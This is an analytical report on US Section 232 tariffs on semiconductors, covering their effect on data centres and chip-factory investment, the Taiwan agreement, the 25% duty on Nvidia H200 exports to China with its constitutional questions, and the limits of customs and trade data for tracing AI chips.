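In CCIA's example, the tariff adds a fifth to the cost of computing equipment (25% of the 80% that comes from abroad). If the equipment is useful for five years, a year in a building without power wastes a fifth of its life. A company would therefore gain nothing by going abroad to avoid the tariff if its equipment then stood idle for a year. Chips lose value fastest when they are new, so even a shorter wait might cancel the saving. The same reasoning applies if a local authority delays a permit for a year.

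The price of electricity matters much less than the date a data centre connects to the grid. CSIS quotes about $10 million per megawatt for a data centre's building, cooling and power systems. If that is the 22% of spending that CCIA does not count as computing equipment, each megawatt of capacity holds about $35 million of computing equipment, and the tariff on it is $7 million. Electricity that costs $20 less per megawatt-hour would save under $1 million per megawatt of capacity over five years.

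This makes a 25% tariff large enough to determine which of two sites a company chooses when both can get power quickly. Companies may rarely have that choice. CCIA cites a Bloomberg report that almost half of the American data centres planned for 2026 face delays because infrastructure equipment is in short supply. Ireland and the Gulf states, two of the alternatives CCIA mentions, have constraints too. Ireland's grid operator largely stopped accepting new data centres around Dublin in 2022. The Gulf states have generally needed American export licences for the best chips, so a company moving there to escape the tariff would still need Washington's permission.

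Capital matters most to developers who borrow. CCIA points to the Stargate project at Abilene, Texas, where 600 megawatts of planned capacity were cancelled in March 2026 amid financing difficulties. No broad chip tariff was in force then. Companies like Amazon can pay for a more expensive data centre from their profits, and CCIA itself expects a tariff to stop few of their projects once work has begun. A tariff would be more likely to change where or when later phases are built.

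### Would a tariff bring chip factories?

A tariff encourages companies to build chip factories in the United States, as the government intends, because it makes imported chips more expensive than American ones. CSIS cites TSMC's founder, Morris Chang, as saying that a chip costs 50% more to produce in Arizona than in Taiwan. A 25% tariff can make up for that difference because it applies to the chip's price, which for AI chips is several times the production cost.

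Nvidia had a gross margin of about 75% in its 2025 fiscal year, so a product it sold for $100 cost about $25 to make. If manufacturing in the United States raised that cost by half, Nvidia would pay another $12.50. A 25% tariff on the $100 price would be $25, twice as much. A tariff on foreign-made AI chips but not American-made ones would therefore be a strong incentive to manufacture in the United States.

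Such an incentive would still take years to work. American chip factories take more than three years on average to go from permitting to first production, about a year and a half longer than Taiwanese ones, according to CSIS. The industry will need nearly 115,000 new workers by 2030 and may fail to fill 67,000 of those jobs. The calculation holds only if chips made in Arizona avoid the tariff, so those packaged in Taiwan would need some form of relief.

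### The agreement with Taiwan

The administration has tried to provide that relief through agreements with chipmaking countries. On 15 January 2026, the day after Trump signed the chip tariff, the United States and Taiwan announced a deal that ties relief from future chip tariffs to investment. U.S. Department of Commerce's *Fact Sheet* lists the main terms:

- Taiwanese companies will invest at least $250 billion in American chip, energy and AI production.
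- Taiwan will provide at least another $250 billion in credit guarantees to support further investment.
- A Taiwanese company building a chip factory in the United States may import up to 2.5 times its planned capacity free of Section 232 duty during the approved construction period.
- After the factory is complete, the company may import 1.5 times its new capacity duty-free.
- Imports above the quota will pay a reduced rate.

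Suppose a company is building a factory that will process 20,000 wafers a month. It could import the equivalent of 50,000 wafers a month duty-free during construction, and 30,000 afterwards. With the factory's own 20,000, its duty-free supply to American customers would stay at 50,000, so it would have to build more capacity to supply more without paying duty.

The quota is generous at the start because it depends on planned capacity. A company benefits before it has made any chips in America, so the government has to be able to tell a serious project from a slow one. *Trump Administration Adopts A Dual-Track Approach To Restore U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Leadership*, by the law firm Foley Hoag, describes the relief as tied to verified expansion of capacity. CSIS proposes annual reports and milestones measured in the number of wafers a factory starts each month.

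None of the chip quotas is in use yet, because the broad tariff they would provide relief from does not exist. Taiwan still has a strong interest in them. Chips and other technology products make up more than 70% of its exports to the United States, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan says it is confident of keeping previously agreed tariffs with US*.

The $250 billion is also less firm than it sounds. Vice Premier Cheng Li-chiun said in November that companies plan their own investments and Taiwan's economics ministry periodically adds them up, according to 聯合新聞網. RegFollower, a tax news site, says the total includes $100 billion that TSMC had already pledged in 2025, although the Commerce Department calls the investments new.

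### Tariffs, subsidies or demand?

TSMC has raised its American commitment three times since the start of 2025:

| Date | Total pledged by TSMC | American policy at the time |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | $65 billion | Subsidies under the CHIPS Act of 2022 |
| March 2025 | $165 billion | Trump threatening chip tariffs |
| July 2026 | $265 billion | Narrow tariff in force, agreement with Taiwan signed |
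| December 2026 | $365 billion | Narrow tariff in force, broad tariff expected |

The administration credits its tariffs for TSMC's growing investment in the US. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) attributes the July increase to the Taiwan agreement. At the groundbreaking of the latest phase in Arizona on 4 December, Trump said that "when you make your product in America, your tariff rate is zero", according to Hindustan Times' *Trump touts his tariffs at TSMC Arizona expansion*. The timing partly supports him, since TSMC's pledges grew much faster after he began threatening chip tariffs.

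The current expansion of American chip factories began before the chip tariffs. TSMC announced its first Arizona plant in 2020 and received a $6.6 billion grant in late 2024, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Taiwan Deal Pledges $500B to Expand US Chip Manufacturing*. It was producing chips there before the United States taxed any under Section 232. ITIF's *Short-Circuited* (2025) counts $540 billion of investment announced in the American chip and electronics industry between 2022 and May 2025. The chip industry's association, SIA (2025), put the figure at $630 billion in August 2025, when it was still asking what exemptions the planned tariff would contain. Both totals include TSMC's March 2025 pledge, so tariff threats may account for some of the money, but they cannot explain the projects that began before them.

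Subsidies also remain. Under the 2025 tax law, chip factories qualify for a 35% federal tax credit if construction begins by the end of 2026, which is a reason to start building by then even without tariffs. TSMC has also reportedly told officials in Texas that a local property tax reduction would decide whether it builds a $22.6 billion factory there. A tariff can't influence that choice because it applies equally in Texas and Arizona.

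The effect of demand is harder to separate from that of the tariffs because both increased at the same time. TSMC's largest customers are American and want more AI chips than it can make, so it would probably have expanded somewhere even without the tariffs. The tariffs may have moved part of that expansion to Arizona, but it is hard to say how much. The pledges are a poor measure. In July the Commerce Department expected $265 billion to pay for 12 chip and packaging facilities, and Hindustan Times still gives the number as 12 after the increase to $365 billion.

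Tariff pressure has not stopped South Korea from supporting chip factories at home. Samsung and SK hynix, the two largest makers of AI memory, have each pledged 400 trillion won (about $299 billion) for factories in the southwest of the country, with government help on infrastructure, according to The Korea Times' *President defends state backing for chip industry against US tariff scheme* (2026). Together, the pledges are worth more than twice the $250 billion in the Taiwan agreement. Washington has warned that the tariff on Korean goods could reach 25% if talks do not ease its concern about a surplus of chips. President Lee Jae Myung responded by defending state support.

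Critics of the tariffs mostly want to make more chips in America too, but they object that companies cannot buy American chips that nobody makes yet. ITIF's *Section 232 Semiconductor Tariffs Could Undermine US Economic Growth* (2026) adds that the price of memory chips had already risen by 90% in the first quarter of 2026. CSIS recommends exempting chips for American data centres for five years and phasing in tariffs as domestic capacity grows. It also recommends faster permits and more worker training.

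The administration answers that companies that build in the United States will not pay the tariff, and CSIS's own analysis supports the administration on the cost to data centres. But the threat has to remain believable for as long as construction takes. A factory that enters permitting in early 2027 would probably produce its first chip in 2030, after Trump has left office, and his successor could remove the tariff before then.

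## How was a US import tariff applied to chips sold to China, and did it limit them?

Nvidia's H200 chips are made in Taiwan, but since January 2026, those for Chinese customers have had to pass through the United States, where the 25% tariff applies. The tariff gave the US government a share of the revenue but did little to limit the number of chips going to China. American officials had licensed about 879,000 chips for China by the end of May, but the Chinese government let in far fewer.

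### The 15% agreement of August 2025

The US government first asked for a share of revenue from chip sales in China with the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for that market. The administration halted H20 exports in April 2025 and reversed its decision three months later (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, 2025). In August, Nvidia and AMD said they would pay the government 15% of their revenue from certain chips sold in China. Nvidia told investors that month that officials expected the money but had published no regulation requiring it.

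The agreement was legally doubtful for two reasons. The Export Clause of the US Constitution provides that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." And the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, under which BIS issues licences, forbids the government to charge a fee for submitting, processing or considering a licence application. A payment of 15% of sales in return for a licence looks like an export tax, a licence fee or both. The government could argue that the companies had agreed to pay, but they had little power to refuse because they couldn't ship the chips without a licence.

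BIS began issuing H20 licences in July 2025, but Nvidia reported no H20 sales to China for that quarter, according to Fortune (2025). By late October, licensed H20 sales had reached only about $50 million, according to a summary of Nvidia's quarterly filing by Game Industry Library (2025). The government's 15% share of that would have been about $7.5 million.

### How the H200 came to pay at the border

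On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia and AMD could sell the H200 and MI325X to China in exchange for a 25% fee, according to the legal news service JD Supra. Billing Nvidia for a quarter of its Chinese sales would have raised the same legal problems as the H20 agreement. Five weeks later the administration instead issued a licensing rule and an import tariff that together produce a similar payment:

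1. Nvidia applies to BIS for a licence to export H200s to a named Chinese buyer.
2. The chips travel from Taiwan to the United States, and the importer pays 25% of their declared value.
3. An independent American laboratory tests a sample of each shipment.
4. Nvidia sends the results to BIS and exports the chips. The tariff allows no drawback, so the duty stays with the US government.

Nvidia can't skip the stop in the United States by shipping chips to China straight from Taiwan. The licensing rule's easier review applies only to exports from the United States, as the law firm Covington stresses in *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). BIS still presumes that it will refuse a licence to ship the same chip to China from any other country.

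The rule also makes it harder to test the chips without paying the tariff. Testing must take place in the "customs territory of the United States", which does not include foreign-trade zones, so a company can't test its chips in a zone and then export them duty-free. A temporary import under bond enters the customs territory, so the testing requirement alone doesn't rule it out.

The licensing rule covers some chips that the tariff does not. It applies to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s, with no minimum for either. Nvidia's H100 and AMD's MI300X meet both conditions but fall outside the tariff's bands, so Nvidia and AMD could seek licences to sell them to China without owing this tariff.

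### Is the tariff still an export tax?

A company that challenged the tariff could argue that it is effectively an export tax. Trump described it as a share of the sales. Forkast quoted him as saying, "we're going to be making 25% on the sale of those chips, basically." Chips for China enter the United States only because the licensing rule requires it, while most chips that stay in the country are exempt.

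*United States v. IBM* (1996) supports part of that argument. The United States charged a 4% tax on premiums paid to foreign insurers, whether or not the insured goods were exports. IBM sought a refund of the tax on insurance for goods it had shipped to its foreign subsidiaries. The Supreme Court ruled for IBM, holding that the Export Clause forbids taxing goods in export transit even if the tax treats exports like everything else. If H200s are already in export transit when they land in the United States, the tariff would be unconstitutional for those chips even though a few domestic buyers also pay it.

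*United States v. U.S. Shoe* (1998) would make it hard to defend the 25% as a charge for government services. Exporters, importers and domestic shippers paid 0.125% of the value of their cargo toward harbour upkeep. The government called this a user fee, but the Court unanimously ruled that it was a tax, because the value of a cargo is a poor measure of how much its owner uses a harbour. The price of an H200 is no better a measure of the cost of reviewing a licence, and the exporter pays the testing laboratory separately.

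The Court struck down the harbour charge only for exports, and the government would argue that the chip tariff is a tax on imports. Older cases give this argument some support. In *Cornell v. Coyne* (1904), the Court upheld a manufacturing tax on cheese made to fill an export contract, because the tax applied to all cheese of that kind. In *A. G. Spalding & Bros. v. Edwards* (1923), it held that export had begun when the seller handed baseball equipment to the carrier that would take it abroad. An H200 on its way from an American airport to a laboratory has arguably not reached that stage. Drawback doesn't help the challenger much either, because Congress created that benefit by statute.

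The government could also claim that a Taiwanese chip that stops briefly in the United States is not "exported from any State". That would be awkward to argue while also applying a licensing rule that covers only exports from the United States.

A court that considered the tariff alone would probably uphold it, but the case is closer if the court also considers the licensing rule. The cheese tax in *Cornell* also applied to cheese that Americans ate, while the chip tariff's exemptions cover most H200s that Americans use. None of these cases involved goods that the government had required a company to import before it could export them.

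The ban on licence fees is easier for the government to get around, because customs collects the duty under a different law, whether or not BIS grants a licence. The BIS rule does not make a 25% cut of revenue a condition, although Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants* lists it as one.

A court may never rule on the duty, because Nvidia, which pays it and so has the clearest right to sue, welcomed the arrangement. Nvidia told CNN that selling to vetted customers "strikes a thoughtful balance" (Buchwald and Eadicicco, *Trump enacts 25% tariff on chips*). If it sued, it could win a refund but lose its export licences.

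### What the licensing rule requires

The rule replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review, so BIS can still refuse an application that meets every condition. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets out what the exporter has to certify:

- **American supply.** The exports will not delay any order from an American customer or take factory capacity away from chips for American users.
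- **Volume.** Exports of the product to China and Macau will not exceed 50% of what the company has shipped to customers in the United States.
- **End use.** The chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons purposes.
- **Customer checks.** The buyer screens its own customers so that forbidden users cannot reach the chips over a network. The exporter gives BIS a list of remote users in China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran.
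- **Model weights.** A buyer that rents out the chips will not pass on the trained parameters of a model to users it has not disclosed, unless BIS agrees.
- **Testing.** An American laboratory with no stake in the sale confirms each shipment's performance.

The volume condition is a true cap on quantity, though a loose one. BIS measures it in total computing power:

TPP exported to China and Macau ≤ 50% × TPP shipped to US customers

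The cap compares sales of the same product, so it limits the number of chips. If Nvidia had shipped 1.6 million H200s to American customers, it could export up to 800,000 to China. The count begins when the product first went on sale in the United States, so H200s that Americans bought in 2024 still add to the Chinese allowance. A cap based on current American sales would have shrunk as American customers moved to Blackwell.

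Nvidia does not publish its American H200 sales, so outsiders can't calculate the cap. BIS can check the exporter's figures, but several other conditions depend on what a Chinese buyer says about its customers. The laboratory test confirms that the chip is no more powerful than the licence allows, but doesn't show where the chip goes afterwards.

### From the first licences to the halt

Chinese companies ordered more than 2 million H200s at roughly $27,000 each, while Nvidia had about 700,000 in stock, according to Reuters figures relayed by Forkast. Between December 2025 and May 2026, BIS received applications covering 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips and approved more than 879,000, according to licensing records released in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026).

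The approval rate varied greatly between buyers. The table shows the committee's figures, as reported by Business Today and in Reuters' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026).

| Buyer | Chips requested | Chips approved |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | about 950,000 | 75,000 |
| Tencent | 150,000 | 150,000 |
| Baidu | 43,000 | 43,000 |
| BYD | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| All buyers | 3.4 million | 879,000 |

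The requests may overstate what companies would have bought, because a buyer who expects to receive only part of a request has a reason to ask for more.

For months the licences led to almost no deliveries. By May, BIS had cleared about ten Chinese firms to buy the H200, but none had received any, according to Shepardson and Freifeld of Reuters. On 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress that "very few" had shipped to mainland China or Hong Kong. He called the quantity "trivial", Quaggin reports in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026).

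The first sizeable deliveries came in August. Tencent and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, each received about 10,000 H200s, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*. China's economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, had to approve every purchase. It wanted companies to keep most of their licensed chips outside the mainland and directed them towards Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run that many chips.

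Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China for the quarter to 25 October, about 2.2% of its data-centre revenue, up from less than 1% in the previous quarter. In November, Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong pending Beijing's permission to enter the mainland, and that several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000.

On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was "no longer shipping" to China licensed products from its Hopper generation of chips, which includes the H200. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* notes that she gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Nvidia's forecast for the next quarter assumes no revenue from data-centre processors in China, according to Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026).

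Beijing's restrictions are one likely reason Nvidia stopped shipping licensed H200 chips to China. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, said that China had largely refused deliveries even before the halt, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). American politics may be another reason. Jensen Huang, the chief executive who had lobbied for the sales, had resigned over his personal conduct five days before the halt, and members of both parties in Congress were pressing Nvidia about China.

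### How many chips does $2.4 billion buy?

At $27,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy about 89,000 H200s. If "several" companies received 10,000 each, deliveries to the large internet companies probably totaled somewhat less, perhaps 30,000 to 70,000. Smaller buyers may account for part of the difference, and Nvidia may have recorded some sales when customers took ownership in Hong Kong. The $2.4 billion also covers all licensed Hopper products (Financial Express, 2026), so some of it may have come from other chips.

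At the same price, the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong would be worth $16.2 billion, almost seven times what Nvidia recorded for the quarter, so Nvidia cannot have recorded most of them as sales. Tom's Hardware reported in August that Nvidia was holding around 500,000 H200s built largely for Chinese customers, and many of these may be the same chips. Subtracting 89,000 from the original stock of 700,000 leaves about 611,000, which is close to the Hong Kong figure, but the numbers come from different months and the match could be a coincidence.

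Since 2020, the United States has treated Hong Kong as part of China for export controls, so chips sent there need an American licence. If Kessler was right in July that very few chips had arrived, nearly all of the 600,000 must have reached Hong Kong in less than four months.

### How much duty did the chips pay?

The duty depends on how many chips entered the United States and what value the importer declared:

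duty = 25% × number of chips imported × declared value per chip

Trump promised 25% of the sales, but the tariff is 25% of the declared value, which could be much lower. If Nvidia is the importer and buys finished boards from a manufacturer in Taiwan, the declared value might be close to the cost of production. American customs law does not add the value of design work done in the United States. With a gross margin near 75%, a product Nvidia sells for $27,000 would cost it about $6,750 to make.

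It is also uncertain how many chips importers paid duty on. The duty is due when a chip enters the United States, whether or not a Chinese customer later accepts it. If the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong took the required route, their importer has already paid duty on them.

| Chips that paid the tariff | Duty if declared at the selling price | Duty if declared at production cost |
|---|---|---|
| Those sold in the quarter to 25 October | $600 million | $150 million |
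| Those chips and the 600,000 in Hong Kong | $4.65 billion | $1.16 billion |

These estimates assume that all of the $2.4 billion came from H200s and that the tariff was paid on all of them. They leave out AMD's chips and Nvidia's sales in the previous quarter, which were below $1 billion and would add at most $250 million. The $600 million is what the government would have received if the tariff worked exactly like the 25% share that Trump announced. The declared values would settle the matter, but they are in import documents that customs keeps confidential.

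### Which limit mattered?

A Chinese company could receive an H200 only if Nvidia had one to sell, BIS licensed the export, Beijing approved the import and someone paid the tariff. The strictest of these conditions determined how many chips could arrive.

Beijing's limit was the strictest for Tencent. BIS approved all 150,000 chips that Tencent wanted, but about 10,000 had reached it on the mainland by August. The American licence was already a severe limit for Alibaba, which requested 950,000 chips and got approval for 75,000. Across all buyers, BIS approved about a quarter of the chips requested, and Beijing then held back most of those.

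There is little sign that the tariff kept chips out. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) reports that a Chinese university's procurement notice on 21 October listed two H200 cards at 437,350 yuan each, or roughly $60,000. An H200 priced at $27,000 would cost $33,750 if Nvidia passed on the full 25% tariff. If the tariff had been the main obstacle, the mainland price should have been close to that, because anyone willing to pay more could have imported another chip. The much higher price suggests that buyers wanted more chips than they could get. One purchase of two cards is weak evidence, and the price may include Chinese taxes and a dealer's profit. But the same article reports that a quote for an eight-chip H200 server had roughly tripled in a year.

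ITIF assumes that a 1% price rise reduces technology purchases by 1.15%. By that rough measure, a 25% price rise would reduce demand by a little under a quarter, and prices would have had to more than triple to bring requests down from 3.4 million to the 879,000 that BIS approved. Chinese AI companies short of chips may respond even less to price.

When a licence or an import permit already limits the number of chips, a moderate tariff mostly moves money from Nvidia or its customer to the US Treasury. Scarcity makes each chip worth more to the buyer than it costs to make, and the tariff takes part of that difference.

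The arrangement probably increased the number of American chips that could legally go to China. Before January, BIS's default was to refuse licences for these sales. Trump presented the 25% as what America would get in return for allowing them, so without it there might have been no sales.

Washington also has no control over the limit that mattered most, which is Beijing's restrictions on H200 imports. Beijing restricts them to reduce its dependence on American technology, and could relax the restrictions if Chinese factories fail to make enough good chips. The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong could then move to the mainland quickly. The tariff would not stop them, because any duty owed on them was due when they entered the United States.

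### When is a price a poor substitute for a cap?

Governments face the same choice with pollution, where they can tax each tonne or limit the number of tonnes. The economist Martin Weitzman analysed it in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974). If a government knew exactly how buyers would respond, it could use either a tax or a cap to reach the same quantity. But governments have to choose before they know how strong demand will be, so with a tax they know how much they are adding to the price but not what the quantity will be. A cap fixes the quantity, and the price then depends on demand.

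For chip sales, a simple version of Weitzman's result is:

advantage of a tax over a cap = σ² × (b − h) ÷ 2b²

Here σ² is the variance of demand, which measures how far demand may differ from what the government expected. The term *b* is how quickly the value of one more chip to buyers falls as they buy more, and *h* is how quickly the harm from one more chip rises as the total grows. If *h* is larger than *b*, the result is negative and the cap is better.

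Suppose the value of one more chip to Chinese buyers falls by $10 for every thousand chips they buy. A breakthrough in Chinese AI then makes every chip worth $5,000 more to them than American officials had expected. Under a fixed tax, they buy 500,000 extra chips. Under a cap, they buy no extra chips, and the price rises instead. The tax gives the better outcome if each extra chip does about as much harm as the earlier ones, since the buyers gain a lot from the extra chips, but the cap is better if the extra chips do much more harm.

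The choice depends largely on *h*, which people disagree about. The House Select Committee on China (2025), in a letter to Lutnick opposing the H200 sales, argued that total computing power drives progress in AI. If training a frontier model takes a certain number of chips, the harm from additional chips could rise sharply as a Chinese developer approached that number. An H200 has the same TPP as an H100, so 879,000 of them would equal about half of the 1.7 million H100 equivalents that OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. $2.4 billion would buy roughly 89,000 H200s, or about 5% of OpenAI's total.

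But China also has its own chips, and its companies rent foreign ones and have obtained others illegally. If each H200 adds only slightly to a large existing supply, the harm per chip may be nearly constant, which would favour a tax. No one has a good estimate of *h*, partly because estimating it requires predicting what Chinese developers and the Chinese military could do with the extra computing power.

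Chinese demand for chips may also rise as the chips become more dangerous, for example if AI becomes more useful for cyberattacks or weapons research. Under a fixed tax, sales would then grow just when the US government most wants to limit them, which strengthens the argument for a cap.

The January tariff also differs from the tax Weitzman had in mind, which would equal the expected harm from one more chip. Trump presented the 25% as a share of sales. Because the duty is a percentage, it falls if Nvidia cuts the price of an ageing chip, even though the chip is as powerful as before. The model also treats all chips as equally harmful, but US officials worry more about a chip in a weapons laboratory than one used to recommend videos. The tariff would be the same for both, and only licensing allows the government to treat them differently.

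### The case for selling with conditions

Supporters of allowing sales say that a ban helps China build its own chip industry. Huang argued that keeping American chipmakers out would benefit their Chinese competitors, because companies that could not buy Nvidia's chips would buy Chinese ones instead. Kessler said in a Bureau of Industry and Security press release that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Trump's reasons were American jobs, manufacturing and benefits for taxpayers, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*.

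The arrangement also excludes the best chips. The H200 is two generations behind Nvidia's Vera Rubin, and the licensing rule gives American customers priority. BIS receives details about buyers and remote users that it wouldn't have if the same companies bought smuggled chips.

Beijing's response supports part of this case. If the Chinese government thought H200s posed no threat to its domestic chipmakers, it would have less reason to keep them out. But selling American chips to China can keep it dependent on them only if it buys them. On the day BIS posted the rule, a Bloomberg item already cited David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, as saying that China was "rejecting" the H200 (Roy, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*, 2026). Huang later told investors that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to zero.

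### The case against

Opponents think the United States should not have allowed the sales. Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, told Congress that the chips would "supercharge" China's military modernisation, according to The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026). The Select Committee said in its letter that export controls were working, and cited reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had to rely on smuggled Nvidia chips to continue training its models.

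Licensing records showed that more than 30% of the approved chips were for companies on the Pentagon's list of firms linked to the Chinese military. Chris McGuire, a former US official, called this "astonishing" and questioned whether Commerce had carried out a serious security review, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026). His complaint is stronger for Tencent, which had been on the list since January 2025, than for Alibaba, Baidu and BYD. The Pentagon added those three in February 2026, soon withdrew them, and listed them again only in June, after BIS had approved their licences.

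Other reports raise doubts about how strictly officials applied the conditions. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three unnamed people who say Kessler pressured his staff to speed up approvals. In December Nvidia's top lawyer, Tim Teter, told members of Congress that the company had shown the proposed licence conditions to Alibaba and ByteDance, which suggested edits. Teter then joined a call with US agencies to explain the Chinese companies' position, according to a committee summary described in Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026). The Commerce Department replied that agencies have long discussed proposed conditions with applicants, and that the final conditions protected national security. It is unclear whether the department accepted any of the edits.

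Another objection is that a government that earns money from each sale has a reason to approve more of them. Even the highest estimates of the revenue so far are small for the US Treasury, so the money alone probably didn't determine how many licences BIS granted. The precedent may matter more, because a national security restriction is supposed to depend on the danger, and other companies can now ask what a licence would cost.

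## Can customs records show where chips end up?

Officials could use the customs records a tariff generates to track AI chips, even if the tariff itself limits nothing. These records can show when a server entered the United States and for whom, but they contain almost nothing about where it went next. A chip shipped from Taiwan to Malaysia never appears in American import records.

### What an importer reports

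When an eight-chip server arrives in Texas from Mexico, the importer has ten working days to file an *entry summary*, known as Form 7501. US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) uses it to collect the right duty and passes the data to the Census Bureau for the trade statistics, according to CBP's *Supporting Statement Entry Summary* (2025). The instructions that CBP (2012) issued for each field cover some of what a government might want to know about a chip:

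| Question | What the importer reports |
|---|---|
| Which chip is it? | A ten-digit product code and a short description, but no serial number |
| How many are there? | The number of machines or parts, if the code requires a count |
| Where did it come from? | The country of origin, the exporting country and the supplier |
| Where is it going? | The US state of destination, as far as the importer knows it when filing |
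| Who owns it? | The importer and the buyer at the time of entry |
| Who will use it? | Nothing, unless a tariff exemption depends on the use |

In customs records, a server counts as one machine whether it contains eight AI chips or none. For some codes, the tariff schedule sets no unit of quantity, so the importer reports only weight and value.

Customs records are also vague about destination. If a shipment goes to several states, the importer names the one receiving the largest share by value. An importer who can't find out the destination may give the buyer's state or, failing that, the state where the broker files the paperwork. CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces customs regulations, also lists a delivery address among the records for an entry, but that address may be a warehouse where another company will finish the assembly.

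The lack of a serial number in the entry data matters most for diversion. If investigators find an H200 in Shenzhen, they can't look up who imported it. They have to start from the manufacturer's sales records, if those go far enough. *5G CATS* (2026), a proposal to use mobile networks against chip trafficking, notes that in recent American cases investigators pieced together the route months or years later from shipping and payment records.

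### Blackwell servers look like ordinary servers

CBP's *Section 232 Import Duties on Semiconductors and their Derivative Products* (2026) tells importers how to declare goods under the January tariff. They give an ordinary product code and a second code that determines the extra duty. For four servers that fall under 8471.50, the result is:

| Server | Ordinary code | Tariff code | Extra duty |
|---|---|---|---|
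| With H200s, going on to China | 8471.50 | 9903.79.01 | 25% |
| With H200s, for a large American data centre | 8471.50 | 9903.79.03 | 0% |
| With Blackwell chips | 8471.50 | 9903.79.02 | 0% |
| With no AI chips | 8471.50 | 9903.79.02 | 0% |

A Blackwell server therefore has the same two customs codes as a machine that hosts a company's email. The tariff has made servers with H200s easier for customs to identify, because they have their own code when importers declare them correctly. But the H200 is an ageing chip, and it is not among those that now matter most for frontier AI.

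Analysts sometimes use the average price of a machine to guess what is inside, since AI servers cost far more than other servers. But very different mixtures can have the same average. A hundred servers with an average value of $50,000 could be a hundred similar machines, or ten AI servers at $400,000 each and ninety ordinary ones at about $11,000 each.

### After release

An entry summary describes one transaction, and nobody updates it when the owner moves or sells the server.

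If a server goes from Taiwan to Malaysia, the exporter files a declaration in Taiwan and the importer files one in Malaysia. If a reseller then sends it to China, there should be a Malaysian export record and a Chinese import record. The reseller needs an American licence for the second shipment, but nobody files an American import entry for either shipment. US officials have to ask the other governments for their records or rely on the totals those governments publish.

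H200s that travel to China through the United States are easier to trace, because they enter and leave the country and BIS has the licence. But the proclamation rules out drawback, which a company can claim only by connecting the goods it exported to the import entry on which it paid duty. Exporters therefore have no reason to tell customs which taxed chips have left.

Customs records list past imports, but a licensing system could give the government a register of chips that also covers later transfers. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes that sellers of high-end AI chips should apply for a licence that identifies the chips, the recipient and any intended transfers. Companies with a good record could be exempt if they reported every resale or relocation to the authorities.

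### What trade statistics reveal

When two countries trade, each normally records the goods. If Taiwan reports $100 million of server exports to Malaysia and Malaysia reports $70 million of server imports from Taiwan, the $30 million gap needs an explanation. Such gaps can have innocent causes. Import figures often include freight and insurance while export figures don't, goods can leave in one month and arrive in the next, and the two customs offices may classify the same goods under different codes. The exporter may also not know the goods' final destination.

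Comparing one country's recorded exports with its trading partner's recorded imports can point to smuggling, but which figure is larger depends on who has a reason to lie. An importer avoiding a tariff under-reports what arrives, so exports look larger than imports. Someone breaking an export control wants to hide what leaves. If chips are smuggled from Malaysia to China and the buyer declares them honestly, China's recorded imports will be larger than Malaysia's recorded exports, but if the buyer lies too, there may be no gap.

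The figures that raised alarm about Malaysia in 2025 came from only one side of the trade, Taiwan. According to TrendForce's *Malaysia's April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025), Malaysia imported $2.74 billion of GPUs in April 2025 and $6.45 billion in the first four months of the year, compared with $4.88 billion in all of 2024. Tom's Hardware's *GPU imports to Malaysia surge by 3,400% in 2025* (2025) puts the January figure at $1.12 billion, so monthly imports more than doubled between January and April. Both articles trace the numbers to a post on X about official Taiwanese data.

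TrendForce says Taiwan exported $2.40 billion of computer systems to Malaysia in March. APH Networks' *Massive 366% chip shipment surge to Malaysia* gives $1.87 billion, after correcting for its use of "billion" where it must mean million. Both cite the same Taiwanese agency, but the first figure is 28% higher. The difference may come from a revision or from a different choice of codes. Neither report gives a margin of error, but the gap suggests that it is large.

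Converting dollars into chips adds more uncertainty:

number of chips = value of imports × AI servers' share of that value × 8 ÷ price of an eight-chip server

If all of April's $2.74 billion went on AI servers at $300,000 each, Malaysia received about 73,000 chips. If half of it went on servers at $500,000 each, Malaysia received about 22,000. Both sets of assumptions are plausible, but the first gives more than three times as many chips as the second.

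The totals also don't show how many of the servers stayed in Malaysia. Anton Shilov, who covered the March figures for Tom's Hardware, noted that Chinese companies are reportedly the main customers of Malaysia's cloud data centres, so at least some of the servers probably went there. Buyers were also rushing to buy before May 2025, when the AI Diffusion Rule, a US regulation that was later dropped, would have limited Malaysia's purchases. In Taiwan's export figures, a rush before the deadline would look the same as a rise in smuggling.

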